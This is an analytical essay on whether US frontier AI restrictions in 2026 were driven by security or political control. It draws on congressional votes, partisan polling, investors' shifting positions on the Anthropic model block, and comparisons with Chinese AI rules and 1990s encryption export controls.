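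Solender points out that crises often bring the parties together, and cites as examples the laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns that Congress passed after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. The September warnings had some of this effect. They brought new attention to a bill by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, that would require a "kill switch" in powerful models, but they did not produce a law. In early December the incoming majority was taking the lead, as Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes.

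Sanders's proposal was the most restrictive of the four, and its appeal does not neatly follow party lines. Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who agrees with him on very little else, both spoke at a "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington in September.

Congress has found it easier to agree on other AI questions. In June 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the NO FAKES Act, a bill against unauthorised digital copies of a person's voice or likeness (Siler 2026, *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act*). The parties also shared the stated aim of addressing data centres' energy costs, but Senate Democrats blocked a Republican-led bill because they thought it too weak, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*.

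### Speeches in 33 parliaments

Legislative debates can be compared across countries on AI and work, though not on frontier models. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) gathered 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments, including the US House of Representatives, between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for terms related to AI, then used a language model to pick out the 5,317 speeches that connected AI with work. The model also recorded whether each speaker described AI as a threat or an opportunity and what the speaker wanted done. Its judgments of whether a speech was relevant matched a human coder's 97.8% of the time.

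Investment and other help for adopting AI made up 55% of the responses that speakers proposed, and regulation or restriction made up 22%. Radical-left parties supported restriction most clearly, and about nine in ten of their speeches that took a position described AI as a threat to workers. Conservative, liberal and radical-right parties mostly described it as an opportunity, and social democrats were in between.

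Members of governing parties were more favourable to AI adoption than members of opposition parties, who leaned more towards regulation. This difference remained after adjusting for party family, country and year. If governments generally saw AI restrictions as a way to hold on to power, one might expect ministers to ask for controls and the opposition to resist them.

That counts only slightly against the political-control explanation. A rule on workplace surveillance restrains employers but gives ministers no control over what chatbots tell voters. Governments can also praise AI in parliament while restricting particular models by other means, much as the Trump administration has promoted AI while delaying model releases. The study reports associations, so it cannot show that taking office changes anyone's views, and speeches are only a rough guide to policy.

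### Agreement without a common motive

A roll call is weak evidence of legislators' motives. Idaho's vote in 2019 was unanimous, but the tally doesn't show whether legislators were thinking of defendants or bail companies. The bill's sponsor spoke about transparency and constitutional rights. One of its strongest supporters, who helped to draft and amend it, was the head of the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail. Courts were using the new software to release more defendants without bail, which threatened those companies' business. Civil libertarians who distrusted secret algorithms also wanted the bill.

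Legislators can also support a weak rule for opposite reasons. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that Democrats may accept a modest AI law as a first step towards a stricter one, while Republicans may accept it to prevent the stricter one. They call this a "pseudo-consensus", because the agreement may collapse when someone proposes the next step. A bipartisan vote to test frontier models could hide the same disagreement if some members want the tests to lead to licences and others hope that voluntary tests will make licences unnecessary.

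Votes are therefore fairly good evidence that members of both parties will accept a particular rule at a particular time. They are better evidence of motive when the rule takes power away from the people who might abuse it. Hawley said the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he would like "to put a little more process around it". An official who valued informal leverage would have little reason to welcome a more formal process.

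In September 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee also approved a bill by Cruz against "jawboning", in which officials press companies to suppress speech. According to Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026), the bill responds to complaints from both parties. Cruz proposed limiting officials while his own party held the White House, so the bill is hard to explain as an attempt to give Republicans control over speech, though he may have been thinking about the next Democratic president.

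## Surveys of the public and of local officials

In surveys, most Americans in both parties want more rules for AI. One might expect them to object if officials restrict AI to keep ordinary people weak, as the empowered-public argument holds. The parties disagree much more about Trump, and about how the government itself should use AI, than about whether AI needs regulating.

### American polls in 2026

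In a widely quoted result from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 74% of adults said it was very important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI systems and 17% said it was somewhat important, or 91% together. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports a sample of 1,202 adults and a margin of error of 3.5 points.

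Because 91% of adults called guardrails important, views could differ by party only to a limited extent. If Republicans are 30% of adults, 70% of them would have called guardrails important even if the 9% of adults who did not were all Republicans.

Quinnipiac also asked about a more specific policy than "guardrails," which could mean anything from a warning label to a ban. Of those surveyed, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed this. Given four options on the pace of development, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

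Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a March survey of 1,397 adults, with full results by party. Asked whether the government was doing enough to regulate the use of AI, 74% said no, up from 69% in April 2025. Among Democrats the share was 88%, among independents 80% and among Republicans 59%. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) also found that majorities of all three groups said the government had done too little.

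In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. In the poll, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Some of the demand for regulation therefore comes from people worried about their jobs, and a rule against hacking would not satisfy them.

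Few people in the AP-NORC poll thought either party had an advantage in handling AI. About a week earlier, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that registered voters preferred the Democrats on the issue by 42% to 29%. Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when a voter volunteered it, which pushes people to name a party and helps explain why the results differ.

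### Where Democrats and Republicans differ

The gap between the parties depends heavily on the question. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, asked what they thought of the president's AI policy, and then whether they put safety or innovation first. In March, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict regulation that might let China take the lead. In a June poll covered by the Fort Worth Star-Telegram, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours safeguards, asked about a formal review of models before release.

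| Position | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited regulation is riskier than strict regulation (Napolitan News Service) | 42% | 48% | 6 |
| Safety comes before innovation (*Trump and AI*) | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| Models should pass a formal review before release (Fort Worth Star-Telegram) | 76% | 64% | 12 |
| The government is not doing enough to regulate AI (Quinnipiac University Poll, March) | 88% | 59% | 29 |
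| The military should use AI in surveillance for security (Quinnipiac University Poll, March) | 30% | 61% | 31 |
| The military should use AI to select targets (Quinnipiac University Poll, March) | 20% | 56% | 36 |
| Trump is handling AI policy well (*Trump and AI*) | 4% | 40% | 36 |

The first three questions are about policy in general, and the parties are fairly close on them. The fourth also gives respondents a chance to judge Trump's administration. A Republican who wants more rules may hesitate to say that a Republican government has failed to provide them, while a Democrat may be glad to say so. The 29-point gap therefore probably overstates how much the parties disagree about regulation, though the comparison is rough because the polls had different samples and wording.

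Many Republicans seem to know that they disagree with the president. In *Trump and AI*, 73% of Republicans put safety first, but only 28% thought Trump did, and 42% thought he put innovation first.

The gaps on military use depend less on who is president. State legislators showed a similar split over police use of AI in December 2021, when Biden was in office. Most Democrats want AI companies regulated and do not want the military choosing targets with AI. A restriction that kept a model from the public but left the Pentagon free to use it would regulate the company but still allow the military use they oppose.

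### Local officials in 2022 and 2023

In an older survey of American local officials, the share of Republicans who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 43% in 2022 to 68% a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. Agreement among Democrats rose from 75% to 84%, so the gap between the parties halved, from 32 points to 16.

Biden was president in both years, and Republican officials' support for AI regulation rose by 25 points as federal rules grew more likely. They would probably have become warier if they had seen regulation mainly as a way for Democrats to gain power. In 2026, most Democrats wanted more regulation from a government run by Trump. Both groups supported rules that their opponents would have administered, at least at first.

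Local officials' views are useful evidence because they would gain little from federal control of AI. A county commissioner, for example, would have no say in which chatbots OpenAI releases. The officials also did not agree with every proposal, as only 24% thought a universal basic income would be beneficial and 58% rejected it. Democrats were still more favourable than Republicans to most specific policies, including rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair.

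The survey is three years old, and respondents could agree that the government should regulate AI without supporting any particular rule. It is better evidence of how quickly opinion can change than of what Republican officials think about frontier models today.

### A seven-country experiment

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) describes a conjoint experiment in which 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal favoured either innovation or safety, put either the government or technology companies in charge, and operated either nationally or internationally. The researchers combined these features at random, so they could measure how much each one changed people's choices.

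Safety mattered most to respondents, who chose proposals that favoured it about 12 percentage points more often than those that favoured innovation (roughly 56% to 44%). They also preferred government authority to self-regulation and international rules to national ones, but only by about 3 points each. Americans shared the preferences for safety and government authority but had no clear preference between national and international rules.

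Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. People who thought AI was risky were more likely to agree. Political ideology and trust in government made no detectable difference. This is some evidence against the idea that the public sees AI regulation as a grab for power, since people who distrust their government should then have been less likely to agree.

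The result is an average over seven very different countries, so opposite patterns in two of them could cancel out. Respondents in China may also have been guarded in what they told a pollster about their government. The proposals concerned AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and someone who wants the government to regulate how employers use AI may not want it to decide who can use Anthropic's best model.

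### Changing the president in the question

Lundgren and Tallberg varied whether a government or a company would be in charge, but not which party would run the government. To test partisanship directly, a researcher could describe the same frontier AI regulator to everyone, telling a random half that it would answer to a Republican president and the other half that it would answer to a Democratic one. If 75% of Republicans supported the first version and 40% the second, with the figures reversed for Democrats, support would depend mostly on which party controlled the regulator.

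A plain poll cannot show this, because Democrats and Republicans also differ in age, trust in business and news sources, any of which could explain a gap between them. Random assignment makes the two groups of Republicans alike on average, so a difference in their answers must come from which president the question mentions. A small gap in a plain poll can also mislead, because each side may be picturing a regulator run by its own people.

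Published experiments of this kind on frontier AI are hard to find, if any exist. A voter might reject a regulator under the other party's president out of doubts about competence rather than fear of censorship. To distinguish these motives, a researcher could also vary what the regulator checks, such as a model's hacking ability in one version and its political bias in another. If changing the president mattered only in the second version, voters would probably be worried about control over speech.

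### Support for guardrails and support for licences

Critics of restrictions can fairly object that people who want guardrails have not endorsed licences or limits on access. Support tends to fall as the question becomes more specific. In November 2022, a Harris-MITRE poll found 82% support for government regulation of AI. Two months later, a Monmouth University poll found 55% in favour of a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs and medical devices, with 41% against. Even the word "regulation" seems less popular than "guardrails". Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found nearly two-thirds of voters in favour of government regulation in September 2026, the same month that Quinnipiac found 91% in favour of guardrails.

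Mentioning a downside of regulation has a similar effect. In the Napolitan poll, which raised the prospect of China leading in AI, only 43% called limited regulation the bigger risk, while 33% chose strict regulation and 23% were unsure.

But in more recent polls, most people supported something close to a licence. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% wanted an independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% would let the federal government block a risky one. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* describes strong support in political battlegrounds for a new federal AI agency, which is the kind of body Sacks expects to become a censor. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters preferred mandatory safeguards to either no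 regulation or a ban.

These questions leave out the hardest part of licensing, which is choosing who decides whether a system is risky. Almost anyone would block a system after reading that it is risky, but officials and companies will disagree about which systems are. People do not seem eager to leave that decision to politicians. A 2025 survey by the group Fathom, cited in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), found that 56% would entrust the design of guardrails to independent experts. People do not trust the companies either. In Verasight's poll, 43% thought rules drafted by the industry were mainly for the companies' benefit, and 9% thought they were mainly for the public's protection.

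In the same poll, 89% favoured requiring companies to publish their safety-test results. Such a requirement would be rather different from the administration's review, which is voluntary and uses secret criteria.

There is less evidence on limits to access. The AI Policy Institute (2025) asked voters whether they cared more about keeping powerful models out of the hands of America's enemies or about letting developers innovate freely and bring AI's benefits to the public. Voters chose the first option by 52% to 27%, including 50% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans. However, few people want to help America's enemies, and the question left out the possibility that keeping a model from those enemies might also mean keeping it from the person answering. A better question would be whether people would accept a weaker chatbot for six months while banks and hospitals used the stronger one to repair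 their software.

People support safety rules more than rules about values. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, asked 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans about reasons for adjusting AI output. Accuracy and safety had the most support in both countries. People were more cautious about correcting bias and about making a model portray society as it ought to be. Americans' political ideology mattered more for that last aim. A government that stretched a safety rule to cover political content would probably lose some public support if people noticed.

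### Whether leaders created the fear

Another objection is that the public is afraid because powerful people told it to be. Quinnipiac's September interviews came about two weeks after the heads of the leading laboratories called for slower development. Most people have never seen a model break into a network, so they have to rely on what others tell them.

The share of adults who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos. It was 53% in September 2026, after the latest warnings. Those warnings therefore did not noticeably change that view, though years of earlier ones may have helped to form it. Republicans had also heard Trump, Vance and Sacks play down the danger, yet 59% of them told Quinnipiac in March 2026 that the government was not doing enough.

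People also keep their views after hearing the other side. In July 2025 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave respondents background and arguments for and against several proposals. CISSM (2025), a research centre at the university, reports that respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation, but that majorities of both parties still favoured regulating. The domestic proposals in *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Program for Public Consultation, 2025) covered deepfakes and programs that make decisions in areas such as healthcare and banking, so the survey did not test whether support for frontier restrictions is as robust.

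The fear may still be shallow. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, yet only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Some of the 27% may have been repeating something they had heard, while others may have believed it but thought that voting could do little about it, or had more immediate concerns, such as paying rent.

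Public opinion gives politicians a reason to act even when it is shallow. Quinnipiac found that 71% of registered voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. Some politicians may therefore endorse guardrails to win votes.

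## Whether people kept their positions when power changed hands

Someone who accepts a government power only while their own party holds it is probably not judging it on security grounds. Republicans took the White House from Democrats in January 2025, so readers can compare what the same people said about federal control of AI before and after. Some investors who had called Biden's mild rules tyrannical said little when Trump's government forced two models off the market. But Senator Josh Hawley had safety concerns about AI companies under both presidents, and some officials changed their minds only when the models changed.

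### Better models as a rival explanation

Models improved a great deal over the same period, so it is hard to tell whether people changed their positions to follow their party or because the models had improved. An investor who called testing needless in 2024 and accepted it in 2026 may have been following his party, or he may have changed his mind after reading about Mythos.

Fortunately, the two changes did not happen at the same moment.

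| Period | President | Best models on AISI's expert-level hacking exercises |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to January 2025 | Biden | No model could complete one |
| January 2025 to March 2026 | Trump | First successes, from about April 2025 |
| From April 2026 | Trump | Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time |

Someone who began supporting federal testing in January 2025 was probably reacting to the new president, because the models were much the same as in December. By May 2026, a change of position was more likely to be a reaction to the models. Most of the officials who changed position did so in the spring of 2026, which favours the security explanation.

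This reasoning works less well for Trump's supporters outside government. Trump put no serious limits on frontier models in his first year back in office, so even a loyal supporter who would have excused such limits from the start had none to excuse until 2026.

Controls on other AI-related technology outlasted an earlier change of party. Internet Governance Project (2025) points out that Trump's first administration and Biden's both tightened them, and describes a bipartisan tendency in Congress to put national security ahead of economic competition. A shared concern about security would predict this, though the controls were aimed more at foreign rivals than at what Americans could use.

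### Investors who had opposed Biden's order

Three days after Anthropic withdrew its models in June 2026, Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, accused investors of inconsistency. In *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*, Masnick (2026) wrote that investors who had feared a shutdown under Biden were now either defending Trump for ordering one or staying "conspicuously quiet".

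Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (2026) mainly targets Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It quotes Andreessen predicting that Biden's approach would bring "tyranny far beyond anything" that twentieth-century communists and fascists had dreamed of. Biden's order required reports but never stopped anyone from using a model. Anyone who found that tyrannical should have found the June restrictions much worse.

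Supporting restrictions now is more consistent with what the two men said in July 2024 than Masnick allows. Horowitz compared regulating AI early to outlawing cars in case somebody built one that went 500 miles an hour. He added, in a passage that Masnick quotes in Techdirt, "When things start happening that do need regulation, then we should regulate them." He had named a condition for changing his mind two years in advance. If he thinks Mythos met it, he can accept restrictions now without contradicting himself, a possibility Masnick does not consider.

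The condition does not explain everything. Andreessen and Horowitz had also said they would back any candidate who supported "little tech", meaning start-ups. When the White House decided in August 2026 not to publish its testing framework, small developers had to guess at the rules, while the largest companies got a briefing. Techdirt asked how the investors could reconcile that with their agenda.

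They have given no clear reply. By 29 June, Masnick could find no public sign that either man regretted supporting Trump. Andreessen published a long satirical post about AI regulation that month. According to Coinlive, which relays another outlet's account, he parodied the cases for and against regulation and drew no conclusion. The post is hard to read as either a defence of the block on Anthropic or an objection to it.

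Jason Calacanis, another technology investor, told the journalist Tim Miller that people like Andreessen preferred Trump "because Biden didn't return their calls." He said business people would rather pay for a hearing than have officials ignore them. Calacanis said he was explaining other people's views, not his own. But Andreessen and Horowitz did complain in 2024 that they could not get a meeting with Biden, although they had met his chief of staff, his national security adviser and his commerce secretary. If access was their main concern, their silence has little to do with security or party, and they would presumably have tolerated the same restrictions from a Democrat who agreed to meet them.

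Fear could also keep investors quiet. Their companies may need the government's goodwill for the next release, which would give those companies reason to avoid criticising officials, whatever they think of them.

*Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report in which executives at frontier AI companies complained that Trump's improvised oversight was more damaging than anything Biden had proposed. They spoke anonymously, which fits the idea that criticism had become risky.

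Dean Ball, who wrote Trump's original AI policy, publicly criticised the administration. Even before the June restrictions, he wrote that federal policy on frontier AI was on a worse course than under Biden. In *Tech World Reacts to Trump Controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos* (2026), he says he can't tell whether the block was "lawfare against Anthropic" or extreme hawkishness about national security, but that it was "cartoonish" either way. He later argued that officials were refusing releases because they had no safety standard for approving them. Ball had strong reason to give the administration the benefit of the doubt, so his criticism counts for more than Masnick's, as does his view that the officials were confused and frightened and had no authoritarian plan.

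### Republicans who moved and Republicans who broke with Trump

Trump's shifts on AI are hard to explain by the evidence alone. Horowitz recalled him saying in 2024 that AI was "very scary" but that America had to win. According to The Information, when Trump signed his order promoting AI in January 2025, he asked David Sacks, "That should take us to the forefront, right?" In May 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks and other technology figures had persuaded him to back off an order on testing models. He signed such an order eleven days after that report. By September he was calling the fear of AI a hoax.

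The models only got stronger during those months, so someone following the evidence would have grown steadily more worried. Trump's changes of position look more like the result of which advisers had the most influence at the time. His security staff may still have been sincerely afraid, but the president's own conduct is weak evidence for the security explanation.

Vice President Vance wrote in March 2024, before taking office, that "one of the biggest risks" of AI was left-wing bias, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Trump’s Anti-Regulation Pitch Is Exactly What the AI Industry Wants to Hear* (2024). An official who worries mainly about what models say may well find a testing programme useful for reasons unrelated to hacking. However, Vance wrote this two years before the restrictions, and he spent 2025 arguing against regulation of any sort.

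Hawley is the clearest case of a Republican who kept his position. The same BNN Bloomberg article, from the month Trump won the election, lists him among those worried about lax safety at OpenAI and other companies. In June 2026 he gave a speech attacking unrestrained AI development, according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. By September he was investigating what Basu calls AI's "existential risk". Hawley distrusted large technology companies before any of these models existed, so his consistency may come as much from that distrust as from evidence about AI.

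Other Republicans broke with Trump over who should regulate. *Why the Trump Administration's Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) describes how the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws collapsed after Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee withdrew her support. In December 2025, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida called for limits on building data centres, and he later called federal efforts to override state AI laws "bad policy". Both defied their party's president, which suggests conviction. But DeSantis was also defending the powers of his own office, and neither dispute was about who may use a frontier model.

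Mike Rogers, the Senate candidate in Michigan, changed his view after Amodei's warning in September. A chief executive's warning is weaker evidence than a hacking test, but Rogers accepted it even though his party's president had been fighting Amodei's company for most of the year.

### Democrats and a government they do not run

Democrats had backed federal oversight when Biden controlled it. If they wanted it mainly for their own party's benefit, they should have lost interest once Trump's appointees were in charge.

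Democrats criticised how Trump used his powers but kept asking for more federal oversight. In August 2026, Gioino (2026) quoted Senate Democrats attacking his "unfocused, ad hoc approach", which they blamed for driving American companies towards cheaper Chinese models. A month later, Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland demanded that OpenAI open its models to federal safety reviews, which Trump's administration would have conducted. After the midterms, Democrats kept proposing new federal powers, including Maria Cantwell's framework.

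A person can, without hypocrisy, distrust an official and want a law that sets his duties. A Democrat alarmed by the informal ties PBS News described between the testing centre and the White House could reasonably want a statute that gave the centre more authority and the president less.

Democrats may instead want this power because they expect to use it themselves. A law passed in 2027 might take a year or more to come into force, and they may expect to hold the White House from 2029, so Trump would have the power only briefly before they did. Some of their proposals don't fit this explanation well. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona, for example, wanted a bipartisan select committee with subpoena power, which would strengthen Congress against any president. The provisions on published criteria and appeals in the 2027 bills will be the best evidence of Democrats' motives, because they would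 restrain a Democratic president too.

### Critics who judged both administrations alike

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, fought export controls on encryption software in the 1990s, under a Democratic president. It opposed the controls on Anthropic's models for much the same reason, that the public needs access to important software. EFF accepts that the cyber risks of advanced AI "may ultimately justify limited regulations", but it objects to rules that single out one company while others whose models have similar hacking ability face only a voluntary review.

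Free-market groups also criticized their usual allies. In May 2026, Juan Londono of the Cato Institute wrote in the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* that the administration "had it right the first time" and had overcorrected because models like Mythos spooked it. In Out of Control's *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?*, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who oppose Anthropic's approach to regulation, said the action against the company was "nothing to celebrate". Thierer went further in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), saying the administration's first priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic".

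These critics agree that the June action was badly handled but disagree about the motive. Londono blames panic, though in a piece written two weeks before the block, and Thierer blames a vendetta. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants more AI regulation, also responded to the block by insisting that such work be done consistently (in MacKenzie, in *Trump Admin Blocks Anthropic’s Latest AI Model*). Party loyalty is unlikely to explain these objections, since they come from people who disagree about whether to regulate AI at all.

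However, consistency is not always a sign of good judgement. If models became dangerous in 2026, a person who cared about security ought to have changed position. A group that exists to oppose regulation would probably have opposed it either way, so its consistency is weak evidence about whether the danger was real.

### Telling party loyalty from new evidence

Comparing both parties is one way to separate the two causes. Stronger models should push everyone towards restrictions, whereas a Republican president should make Republicans more willing to accept them and Democrats less. If E is the effect of new evidence and P is the effect of the change of president, then:

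change among Republicans = E + P

change among Democrats = E − P

E is therefore the average of the two changes, and P is half the difference between them. In an invented example, support for federal testing rises from 30% to 60% among Republicans and from 70% to 80% among Democrats. The changes are 30 and 10 points, so E is 20 points and P is 10. The method assumes that evidence moves both parties equally, but support among Democrats starts at 70% and has less room to rise, which would make P look larger than it is.

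Nobody seems to have asked the same people the same question about frontier testing in both 2024 and 2026, so E and P are unknown. Among the named politicians, some Republicans moved towards restrictions and leading Democrats did not move away from them, which suggests that E is above zero.

The most useful test of one person's consistency is how they respond to limits on an equally strong model from a company they like. Someone who accepted limits on Anthropic because of hacking should accept them for an OpenAI model that hacks equally well. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI, so its founders had a financial reason to protest when the government also limited GPT-5.6, but Masnick found them silent about that too. Their silence doesn't look like simple favouritism, though it could reflect a real change of mind, a wish to keep their access, or fear.

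Sacks comes closer to failing the test. On 8 June 2026 he warned that overregulation could make the United States lose its lead of six to nine months over China (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). Within days he supported the export controls on Anthropic, a company he had been attacking since the previous October. "The ball is in Anthropic's court," he said. Yet he also objected when the administration delayed models. He may have made an exception for a company he disliked, or he may have thought that one model had a fault its maker could easily fix, which is different from making every company ask permission. We don't know what he would have said about the same fault in an OpenAI model.

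His attitude to Democrats also shifted. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Tech Adviser Sees Path to AI Bill That Even Democrats Like* (2026) reports that he told Bloomberg Television in March 2026 that he was "happy to work with Democrats" on a single national framework. In November, the month Democrats won Congress, he was predicting that a federal AI department would censor models. But the framework was meant to replace differing state laws, while the department would approve models before release, so a person could favour the framework and fear the department whichever party was in power.

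### How far these cases generalise

About a dozen named people cannot show how common inconsistency is. Masnick looked for investors who had loudly backed Trump, and he regards the administration as fascist, so he was unlikely to write about any who had quietly kept to their principles. News coverage of Republicans like Hawley and Rogers has the opposite bias, because reporters are more likely to write about politicians who disagree with their president than about those who agree.

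A fairer method would start with a list of people chosen without regard to what they said later, such as every member of Congress and every investor who publicly criticised Biden's order in its first month. A researcher would decide in advance how to count those who said nothing about the June 2026 controls, probably the largest group, and then look up what each person said. Until someone does this, the cases are most useful for testing sweeping claims. Hawley's record is enough to refute the idea that every Republican concern about AI safety is a matter of loyalty to Trump, and Ball's criticism shows that not everyone who opposed Biden's approach went on to excuse Trump's.

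## What the rules say, compared with Chinese AI rules and encryption controls

Most existing and proposed rules for frontier AI cover a model because of the computing used to build it or the damage it could do, and few concern the opinions in its output. The rules differ much more in how freely officials can decide. That matters because an official who wanted political control could use a law that doesn't mention politics, if it let him refuse permission without giving a reason.

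A rule's purpose may show in what brings a model under it, how much discretion officials have, whether they publish their criteria, whether a company can appeal, and whether the rule limits developers or users. Two older sets of rules are useful comparisons. China openly controls what AI models tell the public. American officials in the 1990s cited security when they restricted encryption, but they also wanted to keep their ability to read private messages.

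### China's rules for public AI services

China's rules on recommendation algorithms came into force in March 2022. A company whose service can shape public opinion or mobilise people must file details of its algorithm with the government within ten working days of launch. Interim measures on generative AI followed in August 2023. They require chatbots with the same capacity to influence the public to undergo a security assessment as well. They also require output to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system.

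The clause on values makes the motive explicit, but the choice of which services to cover would suggest it even without that clause. The 2023 measures apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt models that a company or university uses only internally, however capable they are. A drafter worried about hacking would be unlikely to exempt those models, because a model can be used for hacking without being offered to the public.

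The 2022 rules tell officials to register any complete filing within 30 working days, but in practice registration became a licence. In *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) describes how regulators began to withhold approval until a model's safety and ideology satisfied them. Loesel, who works for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, fears that a White House review of new models would change in the same way, until officials asked a company to "explain why your model disagrees with federal policy on X".

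The comparison is only partly fair, because Chinese officials already had a rule requiring them to police ideology and did not need to stretch a security rule to do it. But they did stretch a duty to inform the government into a requirement to get its consent, which could happen outside China too.

China also publishes many of its criteria. Under a technical standard from February 2024, companies must test a chatbot on at least 500 questions it should refuse and at least 500 it should answer. The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. Published criteria protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but not from a political rule that officials apply consistently.

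### American encryption controls in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. For much of the 1990s, American law classed strong encryption software as a munition, so companies needed a licence to sell it abroad. Officials readily approved exports of mass-market software only if it used short keys, usually of 40 bits. In January 1997, a Berkeley student broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. Some companies sold the weak version to everyone to avoid maintaining two, so the export rule also left some Americans with worse protection.

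In April 1993 the Clinton White House announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with a cipher designed by the National Security Agency. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen in. Using the chip was voluntary, but in documents from early 1993 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Justice Department had concluded that such a scheme would work only if the law made it compulsory. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, obtained those documents in 1995 under the Freedom of Information Act. Few private customers wanted the chip, and in 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a way to use it while blocking the government's access.

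The programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy, in 1991. He hurried because a Senate bill sponsored by Joe Biden urged companies to ensure that the government could obtain readable versions of private messages when the law allowed. The program soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years on suspicion of exporting a munition without a licence, before dropping the case in January 1996 without charging him.

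Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, at first even for the paper, and he sued. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled two to one in his favour. It held that the rules required people to get permission before publishing scientific ideas and gave officials "boundless discretion" with too little protection against its misuse. The full appeals court withdrew the decision so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. Companies could then export most retail encryption products, regardless of strength, after a single technical review.

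Encryption controls had supporters and opponents in both parties. The National Security Agency had worked on the idea behind Clipper under George H. W. Bush, a Republican. Clinton, a Democrat, adopted it within months of taking office. In 1997 the Republican John McCain and the Democrat Bob Kerrey sponsored a Senate bill to encourage systems that would let investigators recover encryption keys.

None of these rules mentioned anyone's opinions. Someone checking only for restrictions on viewpoint would have cleared them, even though officials were trying to keep the public from gaining a new ability to communicate in ways the state could not read. In late 1996, officials offered to let companies export somewhat stronger encryption if they promised to build products that let investigators recover the keys. That concession is a better clue to the rules' purpose, because officials evidently accepted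 strong encryption as long as the government could get access to the messages.

The security concern was still genuine. Police used wiretaps against terrorists and drug traffickers, and said openly that they wanted to keep doing so. But the same access would also help an official who wanted to read a rival's messages. For encryption, then, security and control were largely the same policy, and there may be no good answer to which one officials really wanted.

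Secrecy was also less necessary than officials suggested. Congress asked the National Research Council to study encryption policy, and 13 of the 16 members of the Council's committee received classified briefings. The committee concluded in 1996 that the country could debate the policy reasonably well without the classified material.

### The AI rules side by side

Three of the texts are already law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, covers language models that federal agencies buy. Biden's 2023 order is no longer in force.

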